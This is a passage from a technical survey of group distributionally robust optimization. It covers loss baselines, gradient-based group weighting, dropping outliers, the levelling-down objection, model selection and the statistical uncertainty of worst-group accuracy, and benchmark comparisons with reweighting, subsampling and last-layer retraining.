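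Piratla and colleagues saw this happen with a linear classifier and three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples. They flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups, and group DRO ended up training only on that group. Its worst-group test loss was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for their own method.

Correct data can cause the same problem if some groups are harder to predict than others. In experiments by Oren and colleagues, news text was less predictable than restaurant reviews. Without a correction, training concentrated almost entirely on the news, and the model did poorly on reviews. Słowik and Bottou give the example of a group whose pictures come from bad cameras. Training for the worst group would slightly improve performance on those pictures but make it much worse everywhere else.

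### Subtracting a baseline

One remedy is a negative offset, $a_g = -r_g$, where $r_g$ estimates the lowest loss a model could reach on the group. In the example, $r_A = 0.50$ and $r_B = 0.10$. The corrected losses are 0 for A and 0.30 for B, so the weight moves to B.

Oren and colleagues estimate $r_g$ by fitting a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, to each topic. Bigram models predict text much worse than neural networks do, but this matters little if the estimates are too high by about the same amount for every topic, because shifting every topic's loss by a constant doesn't change which topic is worst.

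Słowik and Bottou call the $r_g$ calibration constants and suggest setting each one to the loss of a model trained only for that group. For a small group, they recommend adding data from the other groups at a lower weight, which one can tune on the small group's validation data. If such a baseline is measured on new data, it includes the separate model's generalization gap, which is usually larger for a small group. Subtracting the baseline then lowers the small group's priority, which the group adjustment is meant to raise.

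Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, arrive at a similar objective from learning theory. They define a model's regret on a distribution $Q$ as its risk minus the lowest risk that any model in the class reaches on $Q$, and they minimize the worst regret. For mixtures of groups, this is the same as subtracting each group's lowest achievable risk from the model's risk on that group and minimizing the largest difference. The lowest achievable risk on a mixture is a minimum of linear functions of the group weights, so it is concave in them. The model's own risk is linear in the weights, so its regret is convex and is highest when one group has all the weight.

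Two of their examples show that choosing by regret can lead to a better or a worse choice than choosing by worst-group loss. In the first, the task is to estimate an average with squared loss. Group 1 always has the value 0.1, and group 2 is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The second example lists the losses of three models (with 0.51 standing for a value slightly above 0.5).

| Example | Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
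|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | estimate 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Averages | estimate 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Three models | D | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Three models | E | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Three models | F | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The true averages are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is the better compromise. The worst-group loss is lower for 0.6 only because group 2 has noise of 0.25 that no estimate can reduce. Among the three models, however, regret ranks E above F, although F is far better on group 2 and almost as good on group 1. This happens because the baseline for group 1 is zero, which only model D reaches, and D fails completely on group 2. Agarwal and Zhang note that overfitting can produce such baselines in practice. Baselines are therefore most useful when one shared model can come close to them on every group.

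### Weighting groups by how much they help the others

Piratla and colleagues replace the question of which group has the highest loss with that of which group's training would help all the groups most. If $g_i$ is the gradient of group $i$'s loss, a small step of size $\eta$ on group $j$ lowers the loss of group $i$ by about $\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$. Their method, common gradient descent (CGD), raises the weights of the groups for which the sum of these reductions is largest. Since gradients can vary greatly in size, the practical version scores each group by

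$$\sum_i \sqrt{\ell_i\,\ell_j}\,\cos(g_i, g_j)$$

and puts this score in the exponential update where group DRO has the loss. If the groups' gradients are all at right angles to each other, the score is just $\ell_j$, and the method is the same as group DRO.

A noisy group's own loss therefore still counts toward its score, so CGD helps only if the other groups' gradients agree with each other. Suppose a noisy group has a loss of 0.50 and a gradient unrelated to the rest, while two clean groups have losses of 0.40 and gradients with a cosine of 0.5. The clean groups each score 0.60 and the noisy group scores 0.50, so weight shifts toward the clean groups. With only one clean group, that group would score 0.40 and weight would shift toward the noisy group.

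On the standard datasets, CGD had a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, compared with 85.0% and 86.1% for group DRO in the same experiments. The two were about equal on MultiNLI. However, the theoretical guarantee is that CGD approaches a stationary point of the plain average of the group losses, not of the worst group's loss. CGD may give little weight to a group with high loss if what helps that group harms most of the others.

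### Leaving out the hardest examples

When individual outliers are the problem, training can skip them. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) drops the fraction $\varepsilon$ of each batch with the highest losses and applies a robust objective, such as CVaR, to the rest. The method is meant for training without group labels, where the adversary can put its weight directly on the outliers.

Their evidence that outliers cause the problem comes from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR training on the 5,049 original examples was unstable and less accurate than ERM. They then removed the 1,000 examples that were hardest for ERM models, in five rounds of 200, and CVaR became stable and accurate. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made CVaR unstable again but hardly affected ERM. On CelebA, dropping the hardest examples raised CVaR's worst-group accuracy from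 66.4% to 72.2%, though the uncertainty ranges nearly touch.

Dropping the examples with the highest losses can also remove members of a rare group, because they have high losses too. In Zhai and colleagues' CelebA experiments, the smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, so dropping the 1% of examples with the highest losses could in principle remove all of it. The best value of $\varepsilon$, the fraction dropped, was 0.5%, and worst-group accuracy fell when they dropped much more. With group labels, one could drop a fraction of each group separately, so that no group disappears. They mention group DRO as a possible extension but did not test it.

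Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that objectives such as CVaR are a poor starting point because they give extra weight to extreme examples. Their method handles errors in the training data separately from changes in the distribution after training. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples is corrupt, the bound on the method's error in the worst-case loss is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so cutting $\varepsilon$ to a quarter halves the bound. The result covers linear models with convex losses and an uncertainty set based on how far examples can move, so it doesn't apply to group DRO with neural networks.

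### The levelling-down objection

A method that aims for equal performance can reach it by performing worse on the better-served groups. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down when it doesn't help the other groups. They criticize fairness measures that require equal rates across groups. A cancer-screening system, for example, could meet such a requirement by missing more cancers in the group it serves best.

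Group DRO doesn't require equal losses across groups, and raising the loss of a better-served group never lowers the worst-group loss. But the objective doesn't penalize the increase unless that group becomes the worst. In the example with wrong labels, the loss on B can rise from 0.10 to 0.50 without changing the objective's value.

Piratla and colleagues compared group DRO with CGD on handwritten digits with wrong labels in one group. Group DRO's accuracy was 86.0% on average and 85.9% on the worst group. CGD reached 88.9% and 88.8%, so group DRO's lower average accuracy did not come with higher accuracy on the worst group.

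In other cases, sacrificing accuracy on one group does help another. Słowik and Bottou fitted a linear classifier to a majority and a minority that need different decision boundaries. Robust training lowered accuracy on the majority from 97% to 83% and raised it on the minority from 58% to 82%. This isn't levelling down in the sense of Mittelstadt and colleagues, because the minority's improvement depended on the sacrifice. The tradeoff can still be a bad one. If the majority made up 90% of users, overall accuracy would fall from 93% to 83%.

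Where a sacrifice is pointless, a small change to the objective can rule it out. Adding a tenth of the average group loss to the worst-group loss, for instance, gives 0.53 when the losses on A and B are 0.50 and 0.10, and 0.55 when both are 0.50. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with minimum rates that every group must reach. In terms of losses, this could mean

$$\min_\theta\ R(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad R_g(\theta) \le c_g \ \text{ for every group } g.$$

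Once every group is within its limit, training can improve the average without keeping the groups equal. Someone still has to choose the limits, and no model can meet a limit below 0.50 for group A. Słowik and Bottou use separately trained models as baselines, and the losses of those models indicate how low each limit can realistically be.

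## Selecting a model and measuring its worst group

Training with group DRO requires choosing a penalty, learning rates, offsets and a stopping epoch. These choices can matter more than the training method. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a model with group DRO on CelebA for fifty epochs instead of one, its worst-group accuracy fell by more than half.

Average validation accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a model. Blond men make up about 0.9% of CelebA, so a 10-point gain in accuracy on them raises the average by only 0.09 points. With 19,867 validation images, an average accuracy of 95% has a standard error of 0.15 points, so noise could hide the gain. The average can also favor a model that does worse on its worst group, and in that CelebA experiment it rose with the longer training.

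### What each criterion costs

In 2021, Idrissi and colleagues measured how much worst-group test accuracy falls when models are selected by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and used validation data to choose both the combination and the epoch. Selecting by average accuracy lowered group DRO's worst-group test accuracy by 14.9 points, from 80.5% to 65.6%, averaged over four datasets. Methods that train without group labels lost between 13 and 24 points, so they also needed the labels, but for model selection. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most in the validation set, which helps in deciding which examples to label if the budget covers only a few thousand.

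When models were selected by worst-group accuracy, group DRO wasn't very sensitive to the exact settings. Its five best combinations of settings were within 1.9 points of each other on every dataset. But good settings for one dataset may be bad for another. The best $\ell_2$ penalty was 1.0 on Waterbirds but 0.0001 on CelebA, a thousandth of the strong penalty that Sagawa and colleagues had used on CelebA.

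In 2023, Yang and colleagues looked for criteria that need no group labels. They used each criterion to pick the stopping point for models trained with many methods, and compared the result with the best possible choice. The table shows the loss in worst-group accuracy, in points, from using each criterion on three of their datasets and on average.

| Criterion | CelebA | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | Average of six datasets |
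|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Mean of the class accuracies | 4.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Overall AUROC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 15.0 |

The close match between 14.9 and 15.0 is partly a coincidence. The 14.9 figure is for group DRO alone and covers the choice of both settings and stopping epoch. The 15.0 figure covers only the choice of stopping epoch, and averages over many methods and a different set of datasets.

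### When classes can stand in for groups

Worst-class accuracy is a model's accuracy on the class it predicts least accurately. It is a good substitute for worst-group accuracy when the worst group lowers the accuracy of its whole class. In MIMICNotes, where the task is to predict whether a patient dies, the main problem is that one class is rare, and selecting models by worst-class accuracy sacrificed almost no worst-group accuracy.

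Blond men make up only 5.7% of the blond people in CelebA, so a 10-point change in accuracy on them moves the blond class's accuracy by just 0.57 points. The loss from selecting by class accuracy on CelebA averaged 5.0 points, with a spread of 6.3 points between models. Selecting by class accuracy still worked far better than selecting by overall accuracy, probably because a network that rarely predicts "blond" misses blond women as well.

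A strong spurious correlation can make worst-class accuracy useless for selecting a model. The Waterbirds classifier that uses only the background scores 95% on both classes but misclassifies every example in two of the four groups. The criterion is still in use. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025), for example, selects models by it when there are no group labels.

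### A validation set more balanced than the training set

The Waterbirds validation set makes tuning easier than it would be on most real data. Sagawa and colleagues set aside a fifth of the photographs available for training and put half of the landbirds and half of the waterbirds on each background. They balanced the test set in the same way. Their reported sampling errors imply that about 650 of the 5,794 test images show waterbirds on land. At the same share, the 1,199 validation images would include about 135, compared with 14 if they followed the training set's proportions.

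If the true accuracy on this group is 90%, the standard error is 2.6 points with 135 images and 8 points with 14. Searching over many settings makes the problem worse. Suppose 50 settings all have a true accuracy of 85% on the group and make independent errors. With 14 validation images, the chance that at least one gets every image right is over 99%. The search would then pick a model that looks perfect but is no better than the others. Real models tend to fail on the same images, so the effect is usually weaker.

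Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation set to compare methods under stable settings, and warned that tuning on a skewed set might be harder and noisier. They couldn't make new examples for MultiNLI, so they changed the split, using 50% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. The standard split uses about 5% each for validation and testing.

A balanced validation set also makes group labels less necessary, because small groups then count for more in the average. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports that its method reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on Waterbirds with group labels on the validation set, and 89.3% without them, when selecting by average validation accuracy. The paper suggests that selecting by the average works when the validation data are representative of the test data.

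In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, most datasets had only two validation images per minority group. If a model classifies both correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on that group runs from 34% to 100%. On CelebA faces with a watermark as the spurious attribute, group DRO had a worst-group test accuracy of 4.8% with the true group labels and 40.8% with inferred ones, although only 20% of the inferred labels were right in one small group. Less accurate labels should not improve performance, and the researchers attributed such reversals mostly to unreliable model selection.

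Estimating a group's accuracy with a standard error of 2 percentage points requires 225 validation examples from that group if its accuracy is 90%. If the group makes up 1% of the data, a random validation set would have to contain 22,500 examples, so it usually takes less work to search for members of the group. Methods that also train on validation data need even more. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* reserves half of its validation set for model selection alone.

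### How small a difference a test set can show

In their comparison of methods, Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% for group DRO on CelebA, with a standard error of 2.3 points. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ examples, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so

$$n \approx \frac{0.889 \times 0.111}{0.023^2} \approx 190.$$

The errors reported for the other two methods imply that the test set has about 180 photographs of blond men, which also matches their 0.9% share of its 19,962 images. Each photograph therefore accounts for more than half a percentage point of the group's accuracy.

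The *meval* toolbox for measuring performance on subgroups (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) uses the Wilson interval for accuracies, which is more reliable for small groups than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors". For 160 right answers out of 180, the Wilson interval runs from 83.5% to 92.7%.

If two methods with accuracies near 89% were tested on separate samples of 180 blond men, their measured accuracies would have to differ by about 6.5 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the true difference were 6.5 points, the result would be significant only about half the time. For it to be significant 80% of the time, the true difference would have to be more than 9 points.

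Both methods classify the same photographs, and Sutariya and Petersen note that such paired comparisons need different statistics. The comparison depends on the photographs that only one of the two models gets right. Group DRO's lead over importance weighting on CelebA was 5.6 points, or about ten photographs. If group DRO alone was right on 14 and importance weighting alone on 4, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If the counts were 25 and 15, it would occur about 15% of the time. The two accuracies are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the lead is significant. The smallest lead that could be significant is six photographs to none, or 3.3 points.

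Repeating the training doesn't remove the sampling error in worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues report 86.9% for group DRO on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points over five runs. All five runs used the same test faces, so the standard deviation doesn't include the sampling error, which is about 2.5 points for a single run. On Waterbirds, the standard deviation across runs was 3.4 points, larger than the sampling error of about 1.3.

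### The minimum of several noisy accuracies

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several measured accuracies, and on average it underestimates the true accuracy of the worst group. That group's measured accuracy is correct on average, but the minimum can never be higher than it and is lower whenever another group scores below it by chance.

Suppose every group has a true accuracy of 90% and 180 test examples. The lowest measured group accuracy will average about 88.7% with two groups, 87.7% with four and 84.4% with 64. This downward bias almost disappears when one group's accuracy is far below the rest, as it is for blond men under ERM. The bias is largest when the groups have nearly equal accuracy, which group DRO tries to achieve, so measured worst-group accuracy probably understates the benefit of methods that even out the groups.

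Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in common measures of disparity, such as the gap between the best and worst groups. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws the test examples at random and recomputes the measure, doesn't fix it. The redrawing adds its own noise, and the resulting intervals miss the true value much more often than they should. In an example with income data, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the bias.

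Noise can also change which group looks worst. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) adjusts each group's accuracy up or down by 1.64 standard errors before taking the minimum. Suppose a group of 50 examples has 80% accuracy and a group of 2,000 has 82%. The small group's accuracy is lower, but its upper limit is 89.3%, compared with 83.4% for the large group, so the evidence of a problem is much stronger for the large group.

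### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

When each group is defined by a label and an attribute, every member of a group has the same label. Accuracy on blond men is then recall, the share of blond men whom the model classifies as blond. It doesn't measure precision, the share of people classified as blond who are blond.

The two can move in opposite directions. The table compares two invented models on the CelebA training counts.

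| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on blond women | 85% | 90% |
| Accuracy on blond men | 45% | 90% |
| Accuracy on dark-haired women | 97% | 90% |
| Accuracy on dark-haired men | 99.5% | 90% |
| Precision for "blond" | 89% | 61% |

Model 2 doubles the worst-group accuracy, but almost two in five of the people it classifies as blond are not blond. There are so many dark-haired people that a 10% error rate among them produces nearly 14,000 false positives.

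On the datasets Yang and colleagues plotted, trained models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, the lowest precision on any class. They consider this alarming for uses such as medical diagnosis, where low precision can mean many false alarms. A model with better features could improve on both measures, but selecting by worst-group accuracy alone doesn't guard against low precision.

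Comparing groups by precision can also be misleading, because precision depends on how common the class is. Model 2 is equally accurate on all four groups, yet its precision for "blond" is 74% among women and 16% among men. Sutariya and Petersen therefore advise against comparing groups by precision-based measures when the class is more common in one group than another.

They also show that a gap between groups can come from the decision threshold. In their chest X-ray study, the model's specificity for "no finding" (how often it correctly withheld that label) differed significantly between racial groups, but its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, did not. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but using one threshold for everyone produced different error rates.

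### What to ask of a reported score

A reader should check how many test examples the worst group has, and whether the number after the "±" measures variation across repeated runs or sampling error. If the paper reports only the accuracy and the group's size, the reader can calculate the sampling error with the formula above.

A method that trains without group labels may still rely on them for model selection. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) picks the checkpoint for every method, including these, by worst-group accuracy. This keeps the comparison fair, but someone who has no group labels should expect lower scores.

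The average accuracy reported beside the worst-group score can also be misleading, because two papers can weight the groups differently and report very different averages for the same model. Sagawa and colleagues weight their Waterbirds average by the training proportions, because the test set is balanced. The ERM network from their slides has an average error of about 3% with this weighting and about 13% if every test image counts equally.

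The most useful result a paper can publish is the number of right and wrong predictions in each group. Readers can calculate confidence intervals from these counts, as well as the precision at whatever group proportions they expect in use.

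## How group DRO compares with simpler methods

In three large comparisons, group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI than any method that keeps the group weights fixed or discards data. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it had little or no lead over those methods. Its lead over ERM on these two datasets ranged from 2 to 41 points, depending mostly on how well the researchers had tuned ERM.

### Changing weights against equal weights

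Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ERM and with upweighting, which draws examples from every group equally often. Upweighting is group DRO with a step size of zero for the group weights, so comparing them tests whether changing the weights during training helps. They trained all three methods with the same range of $\ell_2$ penalties and chose the penalty and the stopping epoch by worst-group validation accuracy. They also tried offsets for small groups in group DRO, but at only one penalty strength, to avoid tuning it much more than the other methods.

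| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, upweighting | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM / upweighting / group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 97.0 / 95.1 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 94.9 / 92.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 | 82.8 / 81.2 / 81.4 |

Upweighting alone achieved 88% of group DRO's gain over ERM on Waterbirds and 86% on CelebA. Group DRO still led by 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, or about 2.0 and 1.5 standard errors, assuming the models' test errors are independent. The Waterbirds lead may also come from the offsets. In separate runs with a strong penalty, group DRO scored 90.5% with offsets but only 84.6% without them, which is below upweighting's 88.0%.

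On MultiNLI, by contrast, group DRO beat upweighting by 12.9 points, or about six standard errors, and upweighting did slightly worse than ERM. Balanced sampling repeats each entailment pair with a negation word 44 times as often as one without. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that this emphasized the rare group too much, at the expense of the others.

### A larger tuning budget

In 2021, Idrissi and colleagues gave the simpler methods more tuning. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 combinations of learning rate, $\ell_2$ penalty and batch size. They trained each combination five times and selected models by worst-group validation accuracy. For group DRO, they fixed the step size of the group weights at 0.1, and they don't list the offsets among the settings they tuned.

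They tested two ways of balancing the data, each applied either to groups or to classes. Reweighting changes how often each example comes up in training, and subsampling discards examples until all groups or classes are the same size. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average | Average without MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
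| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.3 | 67.6 | 73.5 | 75.5 |
| JTT | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.8 | 67.5 | 74.1 | 76.3 |
| Reweighting classes | 86.1 | 82.9 | 67.5 | 68.0 | 76.2 | 78.8 |
| Reweighting groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 | 69.6 | 78.4 | 81.3 |
| Subsampling groups | 89.1 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 68.9 | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 69.9 | 78.0 | 80.5 | 81.3 |

Group DRO has the highest average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, it ties with reweighting and trails subsampling by about a point. The methods that train with group labels showed a statistically significant difference only on MultiNLI.

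Without group labels for training, reweighting the classes did better on average than JTT, which repeats the examples an earlier model got wrong, and took about half as long per epoch. Subsampling the classes averaged 69.6%, worse than ERM. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that subsampling can leave out most of a small group by chance. That can't happen to the smallest groups in Waterbirds and CelebA, because each belongs to its dataset's smaller class, which subsampling keeps whole. But subsampling does cut the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, which may explain why worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 82.4%.

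### Why MultiNLI is the exception

Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI. Negation words occur in only 7% of the pairs, so a classifier must learn much more about the text to do well, which takes many examples. Subsampling keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Reweighting has a similar effect if training is short. The best reweighted model stopped after two epochs. By then, balanced sampling would have drawn only about 64% of the largest group, but each pair from the smallest group about 45 times.

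Group DRO raises a group's weight only while that group's loss is high compared with the others, so it can correct a mild correlation without completely balancing the groups. Idrissi and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of sentences, the first containing "remembering" and the second "forgot". The group DRO model recognized the contradiction, but the models trained on balanced data did not. The researchers say they picked this example by hand, so it does not test the idea.

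Subsampling keeps 4.4% of MultiNLI, 4.7% of Waterbirds and 3.4% of CelebA. It works well on both image datasets, so the amount of discarded data can't fully explain its result on MultiNLI. Either the language task needs more examples than the image tasks, or it gains less from removing the correlation to offset the lost data. The experiments don't separate these possibilities.

### Regularization and training time

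Subsampling depends much less on regularization than the other methods do. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with a weak penalty and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points to 70.2% for group DRO, by 12.0 points to 66.4% for reweighting groups, and by 1.5 points to 77.3% for subsampling groups. The theory of reweighting predicts this pattern, because discarding examples changes which solutions fit the training data, whereas reweighting them does not.

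Subsampling also took less time per epoch, with a median of 5 minutes compared with 39 for group DRO and ERM. However, its epochs contain far fewer examples, so total training time also depends on the number of epochs. On Waterbirds, the best subsampling model needed about 175 epochs of 224 images, or 39,000 images counting repeats, while the best group DRO model needed six epochs of 4,795 images, or 29,000. On CelebA, subsampling needed far fewer images, about 45,000 compared with 2.5 million for group DRO.

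Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, because it is quick and less sensitive to its settings. They think group DRO can be useful on datasets like MultiNLI, where the spurious correlation affects only a small part of the data.

### Four types of shift

In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested whether the type of shift determines which methods help. They trained over 10,000 models, using 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and reran the best one with three random seeds.

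They describe an input $x$ by its core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which determine the label, and its attributes $a$. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

They assume that the factor for the core features is the same in training and in use. The factor for the attributes and the factor for the class, $P(y)$, can both be misleading, which leads to four types of shift:

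- Spurious correlation: in the training data an attribute is much more common with one label than its overall frequency would suggest, but not in the test data. Backgrounds in Waterbirds are an example.
- Attribute imbalance: some attribute values are much rarer than others in training, but not in testing.
- Class imbalance: some labels are much rarer than others in training, but not in testing.
- Attribute generalization: some attribute values in the test data never occur in training.

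A dataset can combine several types. To measure a spurious correlation, Yang and colleagues use the normalized mutual information between attribute $A$ and label $Y$,

$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A) + H(Y)},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information and $H$ the entropy. It is 0 if the attribute reveals nothing about the label and 1 if each determines the other. Waterbirds scores 0.67, CelebA 0.11 and MultiNLI 0.04. By contrast, MultiNLI has the most unevenly distributed attribute of the three. This supports the view of Idrissi and colleagues that its spurious correlation is mild.

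Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods help with spurious correlations and class imbalance, but bring little improvement for attribute imbalance and none for attribute generalization. Their main results come from training without attribute labels, so group DRO used the classes as its groups. It scored 73.1% on Waterbirds, 68.3% on CelebA and 64.1% on MultiNLI, which is up to 21 points below ordinary group DRO, where the groups are defined using attribute labels.

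A table in the appendix gives results with attribute labels for four of the methods, including last-layer retraining, on nine datasets. The datasets include MetaShift (pictures of cats and dogs), MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert (chest X-rays), and ImageNetBG and NICO++ (objects against varied backgrounds).

| Dataset | Types of shift | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
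| Waterbirds | spurious, attribute, class | 69.1 | 86.9 | 78.6 | 91.0 |
| CelebA | spurious, class | 62.6 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| MetaShift | spurious | 82.6 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.4 |
| CivilComments | attribute, class | 63.7 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 69.6 |
| CheXpert | attribute, class | 50.2 | 75.7 | 74.5 | 71.7 |
| MultiNLI | attribute | 66.8 | 68.8 | 76.0 | 68.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR | attribute | 68.9 | 71.6 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
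| NICO++ | attribute, class, generalization | 37.6 | 41.9 | 37.8 | 23.7 |
| ImageNetBG | generalization | 81.0 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Average | | 64.7 | 74.9 | 73.9 | 72.0 |

The table omits two medical datasets whose published figures conflict. On one of them, ERM scores 80.4% in the main results and 18.7% in the appendix. Attribute labels don't explain the gap, since ERM doesn't use them, and the appendix reports the model that did best on the test set, which should raise the score. Selecting models this way makes all the scores in the table somewhat too high, so they are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting performance.

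On average, reweighting did slightly better than group DRO. But group DRO scored highest of any algorithm on MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, the two datasets whose only shift is attribute imbalance. It beat ERM there by 9.2 and 5.5 points, so the claim of little progress on attribute imbalance looks too pessimistic for this method. That claim is partly due to missing attribute labels. The three classes in MultiNLI are equal in size, so balancing them doesn't help with rare attributes. Still, Yang and colleagues report that even with attribute labels, the improvement on attribute imbalance across all algorithms remained small.

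### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining had the best scores in the table on Waterbirds and CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced it as deep feature reweighting. It starts from a network trained with ERM and treats everything before the final layer as a fixed function $\phi(x)$ that turns an input into a list of features. It then takes a set $B$ with equally many examples from each group and fits new weights $w$ for the final layer:

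$$\min_w\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \ell\bigl(w \cdot \phi(x_i),\, y_i\bigr).$$

The examples in $B$ should preferably be ones the network has not trained on. Training on $B$ takes only a few epochs because the features don't change.

If this works, the features must already contain the information needed to classify the small groups. A network trained with ERM on Waterbirds would then have learned to recognize the birds, and its mistakes would come from a final layer that gives too much weight to the background. Izmailov and colleagues argued in 2022 that ERM's features are good enough for this, which would make group DRO unnecessary for training most of the network.

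The results on Waterbirds are less conclusive than they look, because last-layer retraining also trains on the validation set, which has balanced backgrounds and more waterbirds on land than the training set. Group DRO uses that set only to select a model. Without attribute labels, last-layer retraining could therefore score 89.0% on Waterbirds, while no other method in the main results exceeded 77.5%. On CelebA, where the validation set is not balanced this way, it scored 73.7% without attribute labels and 90.4% with them.

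MultiNLI provides better evidence that ERM's features are not always sufficient. Last-layer retraining scored 68.5% there, 7.5 points below group DRO, which trains the whole network. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the gap, because the validation set has 82,462 pairs, and the smallest group should have about 600 of them if it is as common as in training. More likely, group DRO learned features that ERM did not.

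Yang and colleagues also tested the features and the classifier separately, again without attribute labels. They balanced the data while training one part of the network and used ordinary training for the other. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, in points.

| Type of shift | Balanced data for the features | Balanced data for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
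| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the classifier for spurious correlations and class imbalance, as Kirichenko and colleagues would expect, but only balanced training of the features helped with attribute imbalance. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that ERM's features are sufficient for only some shifts, although a gain of 1.1 points is weak support by itself.

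The poor result on NICO++ is weaker evidence about the features. The dataset's 60 classes and six attributes make 360 combinations, and the validation set has 8,726 images, or about 24 per combination. The smallest group limits the size of a balanced set, so the new final layer had very little training data.

### Domains that are absent from training

Group DRO's guarantee doesn't extend to hospitals, cameras or backgrounds that are missing from the training data. DomainBed, a benchmark Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2020, tests models on such unseen domains, as does WILDS. Yang and colleagues report that WILDS evaluated four methods on five datasets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* lists both among the benchmarks with mixed results, in which ERM sometimes matched or outperformed methods designed for robustness.

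Yang and colleagues found similar results on three of their datasets, which contain attribute values that are absent from training. Group DRO scored 2.8 points lower than ERM on ImageNetBG, 0.2 points higher on NICO++, and 3.4 points higher on Living17 (31.1% versus 27.7%).

The gain on Living17 is probably noise. The dataset has no attribute labels, so the methods treat its classes as groups, and the classes are all the same size. Resampling them to equal size therefore changes only the random draws, yet resampling scored 31.4%, a difference of 3.7 points from standard training. Group DRO's gain of 3.4 points is smaller than that difference, so it is no evidence that group DRO helps. Several methods also scored exactly 40.0% on NICO++ in all three runs, which suggests that its worst group has only a few test images.

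### Very small groups

The smallest group in the comparisons above had at least 56 training examples, apart from groups that were missing altogether. The 2026 reproducibility study compared group DRO with last-layer retraining on eight of its nine dataset versions, with only eight training examples in the smallest group. It applied both methods to the same ResNet-18 networks, trained from random weights with ERM.

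Over the nine versions, worst-group test accuracy averaged 22.3% before correction, 35.8% after last-layer retraining and 48.4% after group DRO. Group DRO did better on seven of the nine. The average of the four group accuracies, which the researchers used to select models, differed much less, at 71.3% for group DRO and 68.8% for last-layer retraining.

| Dataset version | Before correction | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
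|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two small groups | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 |
| Smiling faces, two small groups | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| Smiling faces, one small group | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 |
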